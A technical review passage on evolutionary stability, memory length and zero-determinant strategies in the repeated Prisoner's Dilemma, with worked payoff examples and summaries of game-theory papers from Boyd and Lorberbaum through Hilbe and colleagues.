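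## Is any strategy evolutionarily stable, whatever its memory?

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable, however much its players remember, if the game is likely enough to continue. Robert Axelrod had argued that reciprocal strategies are evolutionarily stable when the same players meet often enough. ALLC can drift into a GTFT population, and ALLD can invade a WSLS population if cooperating costs too much. A strategy with a longer memory could respond differently to each kind of mutant, but a pure strategy still could not keep them all out. In the donation game, the proof applies whenever the continuation probability δ is above c/b, which is also the level at which TFT starts to resist ALLD. The proof assumes that players make no mistakes.

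### How a neutral mutant gains an advantage

A pure strategy Y includes instructions for histories that never arise when two Y players meet. A mutant X that differs from Y only in these unused instructions earns the same payoff as Y, so Y is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. For example, ALLC earns the same payoff as TFT when the two meet.

Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that a third strategy can turn the tie into an advantage for the mutant. Let a small share z of the population play Z. X and Y earn the same in all their other games, so the difference between their average payoffs is

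z[π(X,Z) − π(Y,Z)].

If X does better than Y against Z, X earns more than Y overall, however small z is. To be safe, Y would therefore have to be a best response to every Z that departs from Y's usual sequence.

No strategy can be, because two opponents can start in the same way and then reward opposite responses. Suppose Z opens with the move that Y does not open with. Y is pure, so it has one fixed answer to this in the second round. Let Z defect forever from the third round if it gets that answer, and cooperate forever if it gets the opposite one. Let X copy Y unless its opponent opens as Z does, in which case X gives the opposite answer and then defects for the rest of the game. From the third round on, X receives b in every round and Y receives nothing. The opposite answer costs X at most c, so X comes out ahead if

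δb/(1 − δ) > c,

which is true for any δ above c/b. A longer memory doesn't help Y here. Y players may remember the opening perfectly, but they need to know how Z will respond to their next move, and the opening doesn't tell them.

In Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, TFT is the resident, tit-for-two-tats is the neutral mutant, and suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT) is the third strategy. STFT defects first and then copies the other player's last move. TFT and tit-for-two-tats always cooperate with each other, so each earns 20 a game when b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. When a TFT player meets an STFT player, they take turns defecting, and the TFT player earns only 8.9. A tit-for-two-tats player ignores STFT's first defection, so both players cooperate from the second round and the tit-for-two-tats player earns 17. If 1% of the population plays STFT, tit-for-two-tats earns 19.97 on average and TFT earns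 19.89.

STFT does badly at this stage, earning about 11 from each TFT player, but recurring mutation can keep it in the population. It has an advantage once tit-for-two-tats makes up about 90% of the population, because it earns 21 from each tit-for-two-tats player. If TFT then disappears, STFT and tit-for-two-tats earn the same when STFT makes up 1/18 of the population.

That balance raises the question of whether a mixture of strategies could be stable where a single one is not. This mixture is not stable. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns about 25 against tit-for-two-tats, which never retaliates because the player never defects twice in a row. *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Farrell and Ware, 1989) extended the impossibility result to every mixture of finitely many pure strategies.

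Strategies that randomize at every move can produce any sequence of moves, so they have no unused instructions and need a different argument. Randomizing is a best response only if both moves earn the same payoff, and then a mutant that always chooses one of them ties with the residents. According to Brembs, Lorberbaum extended the result to these stochastic strategies in 1994.

### Indirect invasion and cycles

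The third strategy need not be present from the start. A neutral mutant can first become common by drift, and a strategy that could not have invaded the original residents can then invade the new population. Matthijs van Veelen named this indirect invasion in 2012. In the ten-round game, ALLD can enter a TFT population this way once drift towards ALLC has brought TFT's share below 10/27.

Indirect invasions can also lead from defection to cooperation. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, give an example that starts with ALLD. STFT is neutral in an ALLD population because two STFT players never stop defecting. A strategy that cooperates twice and then copies its opponent can get STFT players to cooperate. With the same payoffs, it can invade once STFT has drifted above about 10% of the population.

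The repeated game has infinitely many strategies that no single rare mutant can outperform. García and van Veelen proved in 2016 that each of them can be invaded indirectly if δ is high enough. Their theorem covers all deterministic strategies, including those with unlimited memory, and finite mixtures of them.

To see whether populations take these routes, they simulated finite-state machines with no limit on the number of states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change a state's move, or redirect a transition. The payoffs were those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each, and games lasted four rounds on average. Each run started with ALLD.

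García and van Veelen also checked which machines were Nash equilibria. They could do this without testing every possible opponent, because a machine's future behaviour depends only on its current state. For each state i, they computed the most that an opponent could still earn,

V(i) = max over C and D of [payoff now + δV(next state)],

starting from zero and repeating the calculation until the values settled. A machine is a Nash equilibrium if it earns this maximum against itself. Large populations spent almost all their time at such equilibria, but kept moving between cooperative and uncooperative ones. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the departures in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

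The theorem does not establish how long a population stays at each equilibrium. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studied this in a finite population with only ALLD, ALLC and TFT. ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any other strategy earns less against ALLD than ALLD earns against itself. Yet the population cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, and under some conditions it spent almost all its time at TFT.

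The formula for φ shows how this can happen. With 100 players, the ten-round game, payoffs averaged per round, and β = 1, a TFT mutant takes over from ALLD about once in 21 attempts, and an ALLD mutant takes over from ALLC about two times in three. TFT and ALLC replace each other only by drift, which succeeds once in 100 attempts in either direction. Although TFT is unstable, drift away from it is slow, so if mutants are rare, the population spends 82% of its time at TFT, 17% at ALLD and 1% at ALLC.

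Different assumptions give very different shares. With errors, the reactive players studied by Baek and colleagues spent most of their time at ALLD instead. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, describe a 1991 simulation by Peyton Young and Dean Foster in which drift eventually destroyed cooperation even when almost everyone started with TFT. In the calculation above, increasing the population size alone reduces TFT's share to about 50% with 1,000 players and to practically zero with 10,000, since hundreds of TFT players must then appear by chance before TFT earns more than ALLD. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found less cooperation when they dropped the assumption that all mutations are equally likely.

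García and van Veelen conclude that cognition may have little effect on the cycles, and that how mutation generates new strategies matters more. Their results support this conclusion about whether cycles occur, but don't show that memory has little effect on how much of each cycle is cooperative. Baek and colleagues found that remembering one's own last move can change that proportion a great deal.

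### Asking for less than strict stability

In the example with 1% STFT, tit-for-two-tats earns more than TFT, but TFT's share of the population can still grow. If strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, a strategy's share grows whenever it earns more than the population average, and STFT's low payoff lowers that average. With the payoffs above, TFT's share rises as long as tit-for-two-tats makes up less than 49.7% of the population.

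In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) therefore require only that a strategy's share not fall once the strategy is common enough. They compare strategies by the smallest share each needs to meet this requirement. Under a standard dynamic, nice strategies that retaliate need the smallest share, less cooperative strategies need more, and strategies that only defect need the most. Bendor and Swistak assume that future rounds matter enough and that players do not make mistakes. Their result supports Axelrod's intuition that retaliating cooperators have an advantage, but not his stronger claim about stability.

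This result also depends on how players learn. If everyone copies whichever strategy earned the most in the last generation, the whole population switches from TFT to tit-for-two-tats at once. Bendor and Swistak later looked for strategies that are stable under every dynamic in which more successful strategies grow faster. No pure strategy meets this requirement if it uses only the history of its own pair, however long.

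A strategy can meet this condition by also responding to what happens between other players. Their example, conformity, treats everyone as a friend at first. Players remain friends as long as they cooperate with all friends and defect against all foes, and anyone who breaks this rule becomes a foe permanently. A tit-for-two-tats player who cooperates with an STFT player therefore loses the conformists' cooperation, as does anyone who fails to punish the tit-for-two-tats player, and so on. Even so, a conformist only has to remember whether each person is currently a friend or a foe.

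Conformity also has to be common enough. Suppose conformists make up a share p of the population, and the game is long. At worst, they earn b − c from each other and nothing from mutants, while a successful mutant earns b from every other mutant and nothing from conformists. Conformists do better if p(b − c) > (1 − p)b, or

p > b/(2b − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 60%. If conformists cooperate with friends only every second round, they earn half as much from each other and need 75%. This norm is harder to establish, but it is also stable. Bendor and Swistak prove that stable norms can support any amount of cooperation above zero.

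Conformity requires much more information than the other strategies in this literature, because players must know how everyone treats everyone else. ALLC can still drift into a conformist population while no defectors are present. Bendor and Swistak think ALLC is unlikely to take over, because drift is slow and an occasional ALLD mutant would reveal which players fail to punish.

### Errors remove the ties

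All these neutral mutants depend on histories that never occur. If players make mistakes, every finite history sometimes occurs, so two strategies that differ anywhere will eventually behave differently. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd (1989) used this to reverse his earlier result. When mistakes are always possible, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the strictly best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

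ALLD meets this condition, because cooperating with someone who will defect anyway only lowers a player's payoff by c. TFT does not, because forgiving a mistaken defection earns more than retaliating if δ is above c/b. Boyd showed that a modified TFT, known as contrite tit-for-tat, does meet it. A player using this strategy accepts one retaliation after its own mistake and continues to cooperate.

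In *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002), Lorberbaum and colleagues suggested that the original impossibility result might be a mathematical technicality. They kept every probability of cooperating between ε and 1 − ε, but placed no limit on how much mutants could remember. For small enough ε, exactly three memory-1 strategies are evolutionarily stable: the closest permitted versions of WSLS, Grim and ALLD. A player who remembers one round can therefore be safe from mutants who remember everything. Of the three, only WSLS keeps cooperation going in long games with mistakes, and it is still stable in long games only if b is greater than 2c. Longer all-or-none strategies can be stable at higher costs.

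Stability of this kind may also give little protection in a finite population against some mutants that respond to long histories. One such mutant plays WSLS until its opponent has defected five times in a row, and then always cooperates. In a WSLS population, five defections in a row require at least three separate errors, which at a 1% error rate happens only a few times in a million rounds. These errors rule out an exact tie between the mutant and WSLS, but in a population of 100 the mutant is practically neutral, and selection is far too weak to stop it from drifting. If it becomes common, ALLD can invade, because ALLD always triggers the switch to cooperation. In the ten-round game, ALLD earns about 25 against this mutant, compared with the 20 that two cooperators each earn.

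### Limits on complexity

Boyd's conditions allow both cooperation and defection to be stable. In *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1990) found that a stable strategy in the prisoner's dilemma must achieve the efficient outcome, which is nearly constant mutual cooperation, if errors are extremely rare, strategies have finite complexity, and players care only about their long-run average payoff.

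They argue that inefficient residents are vulnerable to mutants that can recognize each other. Suppose a mutant among ALLD players cooperates in the first round and continues only if its opponent also cooperated. Against ALLD it loses c once, which doesn't change its long-run average payoff, and against other mutants it earns b − c per round. A more complex resident might punish this signal, but any strategy of finite complexity has a state that is worst for its opponent, and a mutant that signals from that state can't be punished further. Boyd found ALLD stable because the games in his model could end, so the initial loss still counted.

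Limits on complexity do not favour cooperation by themselves. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) assumes that players choose the simpler of two machines when both earn the same. ALLD, the one-state machine that always defects, is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy. TFT needs a second state to retaliate, but TFT players who make no errors never use it with each other. The simpler ALLC therefore replaces TFT, and ALLD can then replace ALLC. STFT also has an extra state, so it can no longer drift into an ALLD population. The errors in Fudenberg and Maskin's model matter because they give players a reason to keep the states they use for retaliation.

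### Does a longer memory make a strategy more stable?

In *The Effect of Memory Size on the Evolutionary Stability of Strategies*, Li and Kendall (2013) argue that longer memory helps even though no strategy is fully stable. For any strategy that uses the last L rounds, they construct an opponent with a longer memory against which some other strategy earns more. The opponent waits for a particular history, then defects forever if the player makes its usual response and cooperates otherwise. They conclude that no strategy with limited memory can be evolutionarily stable. This conclusion is a special case of the earlier results.

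They then replace evolutionary stability with a different measure, the probability that a strategy is a counter strategy to an arbitrary opponent, and use it to rank the strategies that are best responses to themselves. They claim to prove that the best strategy with L + 1 rounds of memory always scores higher than the best with L. It can't score lower, since a player with the longer memory can ignore the extra round. To argue that it scores strictly higher, they use a lemma that a best response to an opponent with L rounds of memory eventually repeats itself every L rounds or fewer.

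This lemma is false. Consider a memory-1 opponent that cooperates only if, in the last round, it defected and the other player cooperated. When this opponent is about to cooperate, the best move is to defect, because the opponent will defect next whatever happens. When it is about to defect, cooperating loses c but gains b in the next round. With b = 3 and c = 1, the best response therefore alternates between cooperating and defecting, which is a two-round cycle even though the opponent remembers only one round. This earns an average of 1 a round, while ALLD earns 0.

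Even with a valid proof, the measure would have little bearing on evolution. It depends on how likely each opponent is, and an evolving population is not a random sample of all possible strategies. It also counts only exact best responses, so a strategy that nearly always earns slightly less than the best response would score zero. Stewart and Plotkin instead measure what fraction of strategies with a given memory is evolutionarily robust. Li and Kendall acknowledge that their theorems may not hold when players make mistakes.

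They also designed a strategy called MEM2, which starts by playing TFT and then chooses a rule every two rounds. It plays TFT after two rounds of mutual cooperation, tit-for-two-tats after two rounds in which each player exploited the other once, and ALLD otherwise. If it chooses ALLD twice, it defects forever. MEM2 came first in a tournament of 19 strategies with games averaging 50 rounds, scoring 3.05 a round, compared with 2.80 for Grim, 2.67 for TFT and 2.36 for WSLS. In evolutionary runs that started with 5 to 10 of these strategies, MEM2 also had the highest average share of the population after 100 generations, across 50,000 repetitions for each starting number.

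These runs had no mutation, so a neutral mutant could not appear later and make it possible for another strategy to invade. They show that MEM2 does well against this particular set of opponents, but they don't test whether it is stable. They also don't isolate the effect of remembering a second round, because MEM2's last rule depends on whether the player has ever chosen ALLD twice, and the last two rounds don't always contain that information.

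## Can a player with a longer memory beat one with a shorter memory?

*Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proves that a longer memory gives no advantage against a player with a fixed memory-1 strategy in a game that never ends. Whatever strategy the opponent uses, and however much of the past it depends on, some memory-1 strategy would give both players exactly the same long-run payoffs. More generally, if one player remembers n rounds, the other gains nothing by remembering more than n. This theorem counts against what Li and Kendall tried to show a year later, that an extra round of memory always improves a strategy.

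### Averaging out the extra memory

Call the memory-1 player X and the longer-memory player Y. After a CD round, X cooperates with a fixed probability. Y may cooperate after some histories that end in CD and defect after others, but over the whole game it cooperates after a certain proportion of CD rounds. Now replace Y with a memory-1 player whose probability of cooperating after CD equals that proportion, and set its other three probabilities in the same way. In symbols, the new player's probability after an outcome z is

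q(z) = Σ P(h | z) Y(h, z).

The sum is over all older histories h that can come before z. P(h | z) is the share of occurrences of z that follow h, and Y(h, z) is the probability that Y cooperates after h followed by z.

X's next move depends on z but not on h, so X and the new player move from each outcome to the next with the same frequencies as X and Y did. The long-run shares v of CC, CD, DC and DD in the original game therefore satisfy v = vM for the new pair too. With errors, v is the only solution, and because payoffs depend only on these shares, the new pair gets the same payoffs as X and Y. Without errors, the new pair's opening moves may affect its payoffs.

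For example, suppose Y plays tit-for-two-tats, defecting only when its opponent defected in both of the last two rounds, against a coin-flipper. Outcomes are written with Y's move first. If the coin-flipper has just cooperated, Y cooperates. After DD, Y defects again, because its last defection means the coin-flipper had also defected in the two rounds before. After CD, Y's last cooperation means the coin-flipper cooperated in at least one of the two rounds before. This could have happened in three equally likely ways, and in two of them the coin-flipper cooperated in the more recent of those rounds, so Y cooperates again with probability 2/3.

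The memory-1 replacement for tit-for-two-tats is therefore (1, 2/3, 1, 0). Both strategies cooperate in three rounds out of four against the coin-flipper. With b = 3 and c = 1, each earns 0.75 per round and the coin-flipper earns 1.75.

The memory-1 replacement depends on the opponent. Against someone who cooperates at random nine times in ten, the same calculation gives 10/11 instead of 2/3. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief Zero Determinant strategies in iterated 2x2 games*, adds that the players need not know the replacement during the game. The theorem shows only that some memory-1 strategy would, in hindsight, have done equally well.

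### Forcing a relation between the payoffs

Press and Dyson used the theorem to find memory-1 strategies that constrain the payoffs against every possible opponent. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a short proof by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund of why this is possible. Let X play the memory-1 strategy (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄). In any round, the probability that X cooperates is the probability of CC plus that of CD. In the next round, it is the sum of the four outcome probabilities, each multiplied by the matching p. The difference between these two numbers is how much X's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next. Over n rounds the changes add up to the last probability minus the first, which is never more than 1 in size, so the average change approaches zero as n grows. In the long run, then,

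v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0,

where v₁ to v₄ are the shares of CC, CD, DC and DD. The proof assumes nothing about the other player's strategy. If the running averages never settle, the equation still holds for every set of shares that they keep returning to.

X can choose its probabilities so that the four coefficients in this equation equal a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs plus a constant. The equation then becomes a linear relation between the players' long-run payoffs that holds whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson called strategies of this kind zero-determinant (ZD) strategies because their own derivation makes a determinant equal zero.

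In the donation game, every reactive strategy is a ZD strategy, because the equation reduces to x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂ and both payoffs are weighted sums of x₁ and x₂. For example, the reactive strategy (3/5, 0) cooperates after 60% of the opponent's cooperations and never after a defection. If the opponent cooperates at rate x, this player cooperates at rate 0.6x. With b = 3 and c = 1, it earns 3x − 0.6x = 2.4x, while the opponent earns 1.8x − x = 0.8x. It therefore gets three times as much as its opponent, unless both get nothing.

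Press and Dyson call such strategies extortionate. The opponent can increase its payoff only by cooperating more, which increases the extortioner's payoff three times as fast. If the opponent always cooperates, it earns 0.8 and the extortioner earns 2.4, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. With Axelrod's payoffs, the 3-to-1 ratio applies to what each player earns above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. One strategy with an extortion factor of 3 is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), which earns 3.73 against an opponent that always cooperates, while the opponent earns 1.91.

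Press and Dyson also tested an opponent that adjusts its strategy in small steps to improve its own score. Against a strategy with an extortion factor of 5, this opponent ended up cooperating fully in all ten runs they show, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens, but they proved that an opponent cannot break the forced relation between the two players' scores by changing strategy from round to round.

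Other ZD strategies fix the opponent's payoff. For example, every opponent earns exactly 2 against the GTFT player with forgiveness 2/3. A player can set its opponent's payoff anywhere between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, but it cannot set its own.

A player using a generous ZD strategy bears the larger share of any loss from incomplete cooperation. The reactive strategy (1, 1/4) is an example. If the opponent defects at rate d, the opponent earns 2 − 1.25d and the generous player earns 2 − 2.25d. Relative to the full-cooperation payoff of 2, the generous player always loses 1.8 times as much as its opponent. TFT forces the two payoffs to be equal, so it is the boundary between extortion and generosity.

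*Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda, 2021) extends ZD strategies to players who remember two rounds. These strategies force relations that involve products of payoffs from successive rounds as well as the payoffs themselves. One of them, an extended TFT, behaves like TFT if the players' last moves matched. After a mismatch, it cooperates with probability 1/2 if the moves matched in the round before that, defects if the same player was exploited in both rounds, and cooperates if the players took turns being exploited.

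Two extended TFT players do not benefit from this randomness, although Ueda suggests that it may make the strategy robust against mistakes. Working through the possible sequences shows that a mistake during mutual cooperation leads to lasting mutual defection half the time, and a mistake during mutual defection restores cooperation equally often. The pair therefore cooperates in about half of all rounds, the same as two TFT players.

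### Why extortion does badly in a population

Extortioners do well in single matches but earn nothing from each other. Two extortioners playing (3/5, 0) each cooperate only 60% as often as the other, so their cooperation dies out. Against a generous player using (1, 1/4), an extortioner cooperates in 27% of rounds and earns 1.09, while the generous player cooperates in 45% and earns 0.36. In a large population of extortioners, a single generous player still earns 0.36 while the residents earn almost nothing, so generosity can spread from one mutant. In a generous population, the residents earn 2 and an extortionate mutant earns only 1.09.

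In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Shulman (2012) objected on these grounds to claims that Press and Dyson had shown selfishness to be the better policy. TFT never outscores an opponent by more than an end effect, but it does well in a population because both sides score highly in many of its games. Shulman also describes a tournament in which only ALLD won more matches than an extortionate strategy, and only ALLD scored fewer points.

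Stewart and Plotkin tested the full range of ZD strategies in evolving populations. They first allowed only ZD strategies, and started 1,000 populations of 100 players with extortion. The populations moved towards generosity and stayed there. The analysis explains why. In any population of more than two, selection favours some generous ZD strategy replacing any ZD strategy that does not fully cooperate with itself. A generous ZD strategy is itself evolutionarily robust if its loss is at most

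(2N − 1)/(N + 1)

times its opponent's, where N is the population size. This limit is 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 in large populations. The (1, 1/4) strategy meets it, but (1, 1/3), with a ratio of 2.33, does not.

They then allowed mutants to use any memory-1 strategy. Except in very small populations, the residents spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous ZD strategies as expected by chance, and less time than expected near extortionate ones. Strategies near WSLS also did well, although WSLS itself is not robust by their criterion. In populations that started with a short list of strategies, generous ZD players sometimes did better than WSLS, especially when mutation was frequent. The common objection that ZD strategies matter little in evolution therefore holds for extortionate strategies but not for generous ones.

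### Which invaders need checking?

The memory theorem makes it much easier to check whether a memory-1 strategy Y is a Nash equilibrium. A mutant with a longer memory earns the same against Y as some memory-1 mutant. So if no memory-1 mutant earns more against Y than Y earns against itself, no mutant with a longer memory does either.

Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, give a result that shortens the check further. Against an opponent who remembers n rounds, there is always a best response that is deterministic and also remembers n rounds. If two histories have the same last n rounds, the opponent will react to any future moves in the same way after both, so the same move is best. For a memory-1 resident this leaves only the 16 pure memory-1 strategies, plus a choice of opening move. Unlike the averaging argument, the result covers games in which later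 rounds count for less. (Against a reactive-n opponent, Glynatsi and colleagues show, a player needs to know only its own last n moves.)

The memory theorem does not cover the payoffs mutants earn against each other, which matter for robustness but not for the Nash condition. The memory-1 strategy that replaces a mutant's strategy against residents may differ from the one that replaces it against other mutants, but a real memory-1 mutant has to use the same strategy against both.

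In a (1, 1/3) population, for example, selection favours the machine that opens with a defection and then cooperates only with players who did the same. A memory-1 mutant cannot copy it. To always defect against (1, 1/3) players, the mutant must open with a defection and keep defecting after both DC and DD, because both outcomes occur. Two such mutants would therefore defect against each other forever. A mutant that remembers more can tell its own kind from the residents, so selection could in principle favour longer memory itself.

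In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2013) dispute Press and Dyson's claim that the player with the shorter memory sets the rules. To show how much a strategy's payoff against itself matters, they took a ZD strategy that fixes its opponent's payoff at 2 under Axelrod's payoffs. It beats WSLS by 2.45 to 2 in every match, but two ZD players earn only 2 each when they meet, while two WSLS players earn 3 each. In their calculations, WSLS eliminated the ZD strategy even when ZD players started as 90% of the population.

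Adami and Hintze then supposed that ZD players could recognize each other by a tag and cooperate, while still using the ZD strategy on everyone else. These players can replace ALLD if they start with more than 20% of the population, or more than 69% if the defectors also learn to recognize and cooperate with their own kind. Adami and Hintze argue that a long-memory player could do without a tag by checking whether its opponent's moves fit a memory-1 strategy. They did not simulate such a player, but Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, found that strategies trained for evolutionary competition sometimes developed recognition signals of this kind.

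Recognition can help mutants only up to a point, because no pair can average more than full cooperation gives them. Stewart and Plotkin use this limit to extend their robustness result to mutants with any length of memory. Suppose a generous resident's loss is k times its opponent's, and call the resident's loss against a mutant L. With b = 3 and c = 1, the resident earns 2 − L and the mutant earns 2 − L/k. Even if the mutants cooperate perfectly with each other, the left side of the robustness criterion for large populations is

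2 + 2(2 − L/k) = 6 − 2L/k,

and the right side is (2 − L) + 4 = 6 − L. The residents are therefore robust if k is at most 2.

For a GTFT player, this means that g must be no higher than (b − c)/(2b + c). When b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 2/7, less than half of the 2/3 that the Nash condition allows. Selection does not favor cleverer mutants over residents that forgive less than this, although such mutants can still spread by random drift. Between the two limits, no mutant earns more against the residents than the residents earn against each other, but mutants that recognize their own kind can have an advantage as a group.

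### Several opponents at once

Longer memory can also help when a player meets different opponents and does not know which one it is facing. Suppose half of a player's opponents use the reactive strategy (0.9, 0.1) and half use (0.6, 0.4). With b = 3 and c = 1, the best response to the first is to always cooperate, which earns 1.7 a round. The best response to the second is to always defect, which earns 1.2. A player with unlimited memory can count its opponent's responses during a long trial period, work out which type it has met, and then use the best response to that type. In an endless game the trial does not lower the player's average payoff, which is 1.45 a round across both types.

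A memory-1 player cannot match this. To cooperate constantly with the first type, it has to cooperate after both CC and CD, since that type sometimes defects. But then it can never stop cooperating with the second type. Always cooperating earns 1.25 on average and always defecting earns 0.75. A memory-1 strategy would be enough against either opponent alone, but the two require different strategies.

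Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, looked for this effect using 152 pairs of randomly chosen memory-1 opponents. For each pair, they searched for the memory-1 strategy with the highest average payoff against the two. They compared it with an optimized version of Gambler, a strategy that uses the opponent's first two moves and each player's most recent move. Gambler has 16 conditional probabilities and one for its opening move. Gambler's games each lasted 500 rounds, and the players made no errors.

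As expected, Gambler never scored less than the best memory-1 strategy, since it can ignore the opening moves and play any memory-1 strategy. It often scored more, which shows that even two old moves can help identify an opponent. In an evolving population, the size of this benefit depends on how varied the population is. If mutants are rare, nearly everyone uses the same strategy, so identifying opponents helps little.

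Glynatsi and Knight also questioned whether extortion was a good way to use one round of memory. In 1,000 trials with two opponents, the best memory-1 strategies were sometimes close to extortionate but often far from it.

Remembering two moves is not always enough. Zhu and Lin show that against an opponent drawn at random from several fixed-memory types, the best response may require remembering more than any fixed number of rounds. Each new round can change how likely the different types are, so evidence from early in the game may remain useful. The best response can also be very hard to compute.

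Press and Dyson's theorem holds despite these objections, because it concerns a single opponent with a fixed memory-1 strategy. It does not apply to the negotiating extortioner they also describe, who demands less after seeing signs that an opponent is refusing to cooperate. Shulman notes that a player who changes strategy in response to the opponent's behaviour is using one strategy with a long memory. Even against a fixed memory-1 opponent, a player may need a long memory to discover that opponent's strategy. Once it knows the strategy, it can choose its best memory-1 response and forget the earlier moves.

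## What does a second or third remembered round add?

Against residents with a fixed memory-1 strategy, a mutant gains nothing by remembering more than one round. Residents may still benefit from a longer memory, because it lets them punish for longer. WSLS residents punish a defection for only one round, which is too little to deter ALLD when b is below 2c. In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) looked for the strategies that make the best use of additional rounds. There are far too many memory-3 strategies to test, so they began with three properties that a successful cooperative strategy should have and worked out which strategies have all three.

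### From three requirements to one family of strategies

The strategy must keep cooperating after mutual cooperation. It must also correct errors, so that two players using it return to mutual cooperation within k + 1 rounds, whatever happened before. Finally, it must retaliate by defecting in each of the next k rounds after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. Retaliation limits what defectors can gain and stops more forgiving strategies from spreading among the residents. TFT and Grim keep cooperating after mutual cooperation but do not correct errors. ALLC corrects errors at once but never retaliates.

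Suppose two players with such a strategy are cooperating and player A defects by mistake. Player B must defect for k rounds. If A cooperated in any of those rounds, B would be exploiting A, so A would have to defect for another k rounds and the pair would miss its deadline for returning to cooperation. A must therefore defect for k rounds as well, and both must cooperate in the round after that. At that point, both players see only mutual defection in the last k rounds.

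The three properties lead to the all-or-none strategy AONk, which cooperates if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds and defects otherwise. AON1 is WSLS. Hilbe and colleagues prove that any strategy with these properties must behave like AONk, except after histories that it could reach only through its own mistakes. Strategies resembling AON2 had already appeared in simulations by Lindgren and by Hauert and Schuster.

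With one round of memory, WSLS is the only pure strategy that meets the requirements. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists the 16 pure memory-1 strategies, and only ALLC, WSLS and (1, 1, 1, 0) cooperate fully with themselves when errors are rare. Of these three, ALLC and (1, 1, 1, 0) keep cooperating with a player who exploits them.

Two AON2 players with b = 3 and c = 1 recover from a mistake as follows.

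| Round | Player A | Player B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |

In round 3, both players still remember the mismatch in round 1, but by round 4 they remember only two rounds of matching moves. Over the first three rounds, A earns 3 and B earns −1. Without the mistake, each would have earned 6.

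### How much benefit AONk needs

A player who defects deliberately against AONk saves c once and then loses b − c in each of the k rounds of punishment. The defection does not pay if k(b − c) is at least c, which means

b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k.

The threshold for b/c is 2 for WSLS, 1.5 for AON2 and 1.33 for AON3. Defecting forever is no better than defecting once, because ALLD receives b only once every k + 1 rounds, and b/(k + 1) is more than b − c only if b/c is below the same threshold. Cooperating during the punishment is even worse, because the player loses c and the k rounds start again. Above the threshold, no opponent can earn more against AONk than AONk players earn from each other, however much it remembers. For other payoffs the condition is k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). Axelrod's payoffs make the right side 1, so WSLS only just meets it.

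The threat of punishment is weaker when the game may end before the punishment is complete. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, AON2 deters a defection when δ + δ² is at least c/(b − c). This is the donation-game form of a condition in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021). With b = 2 and c = 1, AON2 deters defection if games last at least about 2.6 rounds on average. At these payoffs, WSLS needs δ to be at least 1, so it doesn't deter defection in any game that can end.

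A longer punishment also helps AONk invade. Against ALLD, an AONk player cooperates once in k + 1 rounds, so it loses less as k rises. Without errors, it earns more than ALLD when its share of the population is above c/[k(b − c)]. The one-third law then gives the benefit above which selection favours a single AONk mutant replacing ALLD in a large population.

| k | b/c at which AONk is stable | Share needed to out-earn ALLD (b = 3, c = 1) | b/c above which selection favours AONk replacing ALLD | Cooperation with its own kind (1% errors) |
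|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (WSLS) | 2 | 50% | 4 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% | 2.5 | 95.2% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 17% | 2 | 93.3% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 10% | 1.6 | 89.7% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 5% | 1.3 | 81.2% |

The second and third remembered rounds bring most of the improvement. Together they lower the stability threshold by two thirds of a unit, and all further rounds combined can lower it by at most another third of a unit.

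### The price of punishing for longer

The last column of the table falls because AONk players punish mistakes as severely as deliberate defections. Two AONk players see the same history, so they always intend the same move. Their moves match unless exactly one of them slips, which gives a probability of q = (1 − ε)² + ε² in every round. They intend to cooperate if the last k rounds all matched, and this has probability qᵏ. The cooperation rate is therefore

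ε + (1 − 2ε)qᵏ,

a formula that Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, derive for groups of any size. An isolated slip leads to 2k + 1 defections in total, counting the slip itself.

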